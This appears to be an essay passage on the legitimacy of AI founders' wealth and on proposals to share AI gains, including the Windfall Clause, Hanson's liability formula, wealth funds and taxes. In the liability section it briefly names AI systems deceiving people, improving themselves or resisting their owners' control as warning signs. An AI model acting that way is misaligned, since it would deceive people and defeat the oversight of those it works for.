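An unexpectedly large prize doesn't by itself cancel an agreement. Suppose five colleagues put $2 each into a lottery ticket and agree to split the winnings. If they win $500 million, none of them can keep it all on the grounds that they had only small prizes in mind when they agreed. The founder can argue that his agreement with his investors is just as binding now that the company is worth trillions.

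He is right about what he and his investors owe each other. But the bus driver was not part of their agreement, and she has to respect it because of rules the public wrote for ordinary companies. Those rules work tolerably well because several other conditions usually hold.

One is that companies can usually pay for the damage they do. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. If an AI company is worth $10 trillion and its system kills eight billion people, whose lives we value at $1 million each, the damage is $8,000 trillion, or 800 times what the company could pay. Limited liability shifts only a small risk from a bakery's owner onto other people, but it shifts almost all of the risk from the AI company's founder.

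Large fortunes usually break up through inheritance. Astral Codex Ten points out that if a tycoon has four children, and each of them has four, the shares soon shrink to an ordinary size. After five generations, each descendant would get 1/1,024 of the fortune, or about $22 million of a $23 billion stake that did not grow. But if medicine in 2045 lets the founder live for thousands of years, his heirs may never inherit the fortune.

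Existing law also doesn't cover most of the prize. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body. American law since 2015 has let citizens own material they extract from asteroids, but nobody has passed a law on who may own a galaxy. So existing rules entitle the founder to his shares and the money he gets from them. Turning those shares into galaxies would take a new rule, and the bus driver could ask for a say in writing it.

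### Bostrom and Dai on openly held companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom proposes a way to give more people a stake without replacing companies. Private companies would develop advanced AI, people and governments all over the world could buy their shares, and the host country would regulate the companies. If Kenya bought 1% of every leading AI company, for example, its citizens would get some of the profits. One reader suggested that governments buy only from existing shareholders, so that the companies get no extra money to speed up development.

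Wei Dai, who had turned down the early invitation to invest in Anthropic, objected. He thinks founders and early investors made the future worse by raising the risk of catastrophe, so he finds it hard to accept a plan that seems to legitimise giving them extra influence over the universe, ownership of more of it, or even just extremely high returns. He added that people with other political views would have their own reasons to object to such a windfall for a small group, and that Bostrom had not discussed this.

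Bostrom asked whether AI should be held to a different standard from the rest of the economy, where financial rewards have little to do with whether someone raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. He said one could argue that this is the system people have for cooperating, and that there should be a presumption against later confiscating what they invested under its rules. Those who think founders behaved badly might do better to praise them less. He noted that most people, then and now, seem to approve of developing more advanced AI.

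He also thought governments could tax the results. He suggested, for example, an extra 10% tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, or above 1% of a country's annual output. Rates close to 100% would be confiscation and would no longer fit his proposal, but he saw plenty of room below that.

Bostrom's reply only partly addresses Dai's objection. Bostrom gives a good reason not to take back what people already have, but Dai objects to a plan for the future, and a presumption against confiscation is not a reason to build the next system around the same owners. A government could leave every existing share alone and still decide that shares give their owners no special claim to anything beyond Earth.

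The tax Bostrom gives as an example would also leave present fortunes untouched. An Anthropic founder's $23 billion would have to grow more than fortyfold before the extra rate applied. Even then it would make little difference, because a founder with gains of $10 trillion would pay an extra $900 billion, or 9% of those gains.

Others suggested holding companies to account for harm instead. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that an AI company owe damages of

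$$D = (M + H) \times F^{N}$$

when its system hurts someone. $H$ is the harm to the victims. $M$ and $F$ are numbers that lawmakers choose, with $F$ greater than 1, and $N$ is how many of eight warning signs contributed, such as the system deceiving people, improving itself or resisting its owners' control. If $M$ is $10 million, $F$ is 2, the harm is $100 million and five signs were present, the company owes $3.5 billion. This would cut the premium of reckless founders without anyone having to estimate how much they endangered the world. It catches only those whose recklessness leads to a smaller accident first, though, and a founder who is lucky until 2045 pays nothing.

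Another commenter asked why the first employees of an AI company couldn't take a fixed salary and no shares. Someone asked why those employees would agree to this, since they usually have a say in such decisions. The commenter answered that the largest owners could sign a contract to give up some of their power, which would take effect only if the others signed too, so nobody would have to go first.

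### Ways to share the gains

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a contract that a company signs before it knows whether it will become enormously rich. If its profits pass a certain share of world output, it must give part of them away for the benefit of humanity. In their example, the company gives nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If the world produces $120 trillion a year, the payments are as follows.

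| Company's profit in one year | Part of world output | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.08% | nothing |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $11 billion |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.2 trillion |
| $60 trillion | 50% | $26 trillion |

Signing the clause early has a low expected cost, because most companies will never earn enough profit to trigger it. It fits the argument from legitimate expectations well, since anyone who buys shares afterwards knows about it. Its main weakness is that a company can keep its reported profits low by spending its income on growth, as Amazon did for years. No leading AI company appears to have adopted the clause, and Anthropic would be harder to persuade after its sale, with thousands of outside shareholders.

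In April 2026, OpenAI instead proposed a public wealth fund. According to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth*, AI companies would help to start the fund, which would buy long-term assets and later pay dividends to Americans, including those who own no shares. Altman said the aim was "to start a conversation", and Quartz judged most of the wider plan unlikely to become law under the Trump administration. By June, OpenAI was also discussing with the administration whether the government might take a stake in the company, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*.

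Taxes are the most familiar method. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* describes a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth that California unions wanted on the November 2026 ballot. A 5% tax would take about $1.15 billion from a $23 billion stake. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has urged billionaires to support a sensible tax on AI wealth, warning that otherwise they would get one "designed by a mob".

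| Method | Who pays | Who receives | When it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign | Humanity | Profits above 0.1% of world output, in the example | Proposal from 2020 |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | AI companies, at first | Americans | Dividends at some later date | Proposal from April 2026 |
| Bostrom's extra tax | People with gains above $1 trillion | The taxing country | When gains pass the limit | Illustration in a forum reply |
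| One-time 5% wealth tax | Billionaires in California | State services | Once | Proposed for the November 2026 ballot |

Now that anyone can buy Anthropic shares, a levy on the company's stock would fall on recent buyers as well as early employees. In 1997 the British government imposed a one-off tax of £5.2 billion on privatised companies because earlier governments had sold them too cheaply. Critics complained that many of the original buyers had already taken their profits, so the tax fell on people who had bought later at full price. Similarly, a saver who bought Anthropic at $111.50 when trading opened had lost money by the end of the day, but she would pay the levy at the same rate as an employee who got in at 52 cents. A tax on each person's gains would treat them differently. But Americans pay tax on most gains only when they sell, so a founder who never sells could put it off indefinitely.

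Most of these methods give the bus driver money and leave somebody else in charge of the companies. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the proposals by how much control they give ordinary people. Charity gives them none, and Trammell and Ho don't know of anyone who proposes to rely on it alone. A basic income lets them vote for the politicians who tax the companies. With a public wealth fund, their government can also act as a shareholder, and if they own the shares themselves, they can vote directly. The most extreme version would give citizens a switch to turn off some of the machines, much as workers can now go on strike.

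Musk responded to Anthropic's fund by announcing that he would give every child in the United States one share in his company SpaceX, worth about $150. In Marketplace, the law professor Ray Madoff estimates that the gift would total roughly $10 billion, and that Musk could save about $7 billion in tax if he used a charitable vehicle.

### Would the shares still be worth anything?

If advanced AI upsets every arrangement of power, the founder's shares from 2026 may be worth very little in 2045, because the institutions that upheld them may no longer exist.

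Investors don't seem to expect AGI to make their shares worthless. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reports that $35 billion of Amazon's investment in OpenAI depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. Amazon would hardly agree to buy more shares when OpenAI reaches AGI if it expected them to lose their value then. This is modest evidence, because OpenAI was more likely to go public than to reach AGI.

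Some of Scott Alexander's critics think whoever controls the AI systems will replace the shareholders. One of them pointed out that new elites often overthrow old ones after a big change in technology, as factory owners displaced landed aristocrats. Alexander answered that nobody could take over without help from people in government and business, some of whom would probably be large shareholders. But he accepted that in such a world the richest tycoon would rank below the few people who controlled the AI.

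Shares could also lose value even if property rights stay intact. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that once AI can do every essential task, physical capital such as chips and robots will be the scarcest thing the economy needs, and nearly all income will eventually go to its owners. They therefore think only policies that spread the ownership of machines, or tax the income from them, will reduce inequality for long. If they are right, a founder whose company writes excellent software but rents its computers might see most of the money go to the computers' owners.

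Governments could slowly shrink the founder's share without confiscating anything. If the world's wealth grew by 25% a year and taxes limited the growth of the founder's wealth to 20%, his share would halve every 17 years. A founder who started with 1% of the world's wealth would own less than 0.02% after a century. Astral Codex Ten calls such taxes quite likely, because voters who tolerate billionaires while the economy needs them may not tolerate immortal ones who do no work.

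If nobody does this, ordinary people who save could become rich too, though they would not catch up with founders. In one of Astral Codex Ten's examples, everyone gets $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in a single year. A bus driver who saved half would have $25 million by the end of the year. A founder who started with $1 billion would have $1 trillion, 40,000 times as much.
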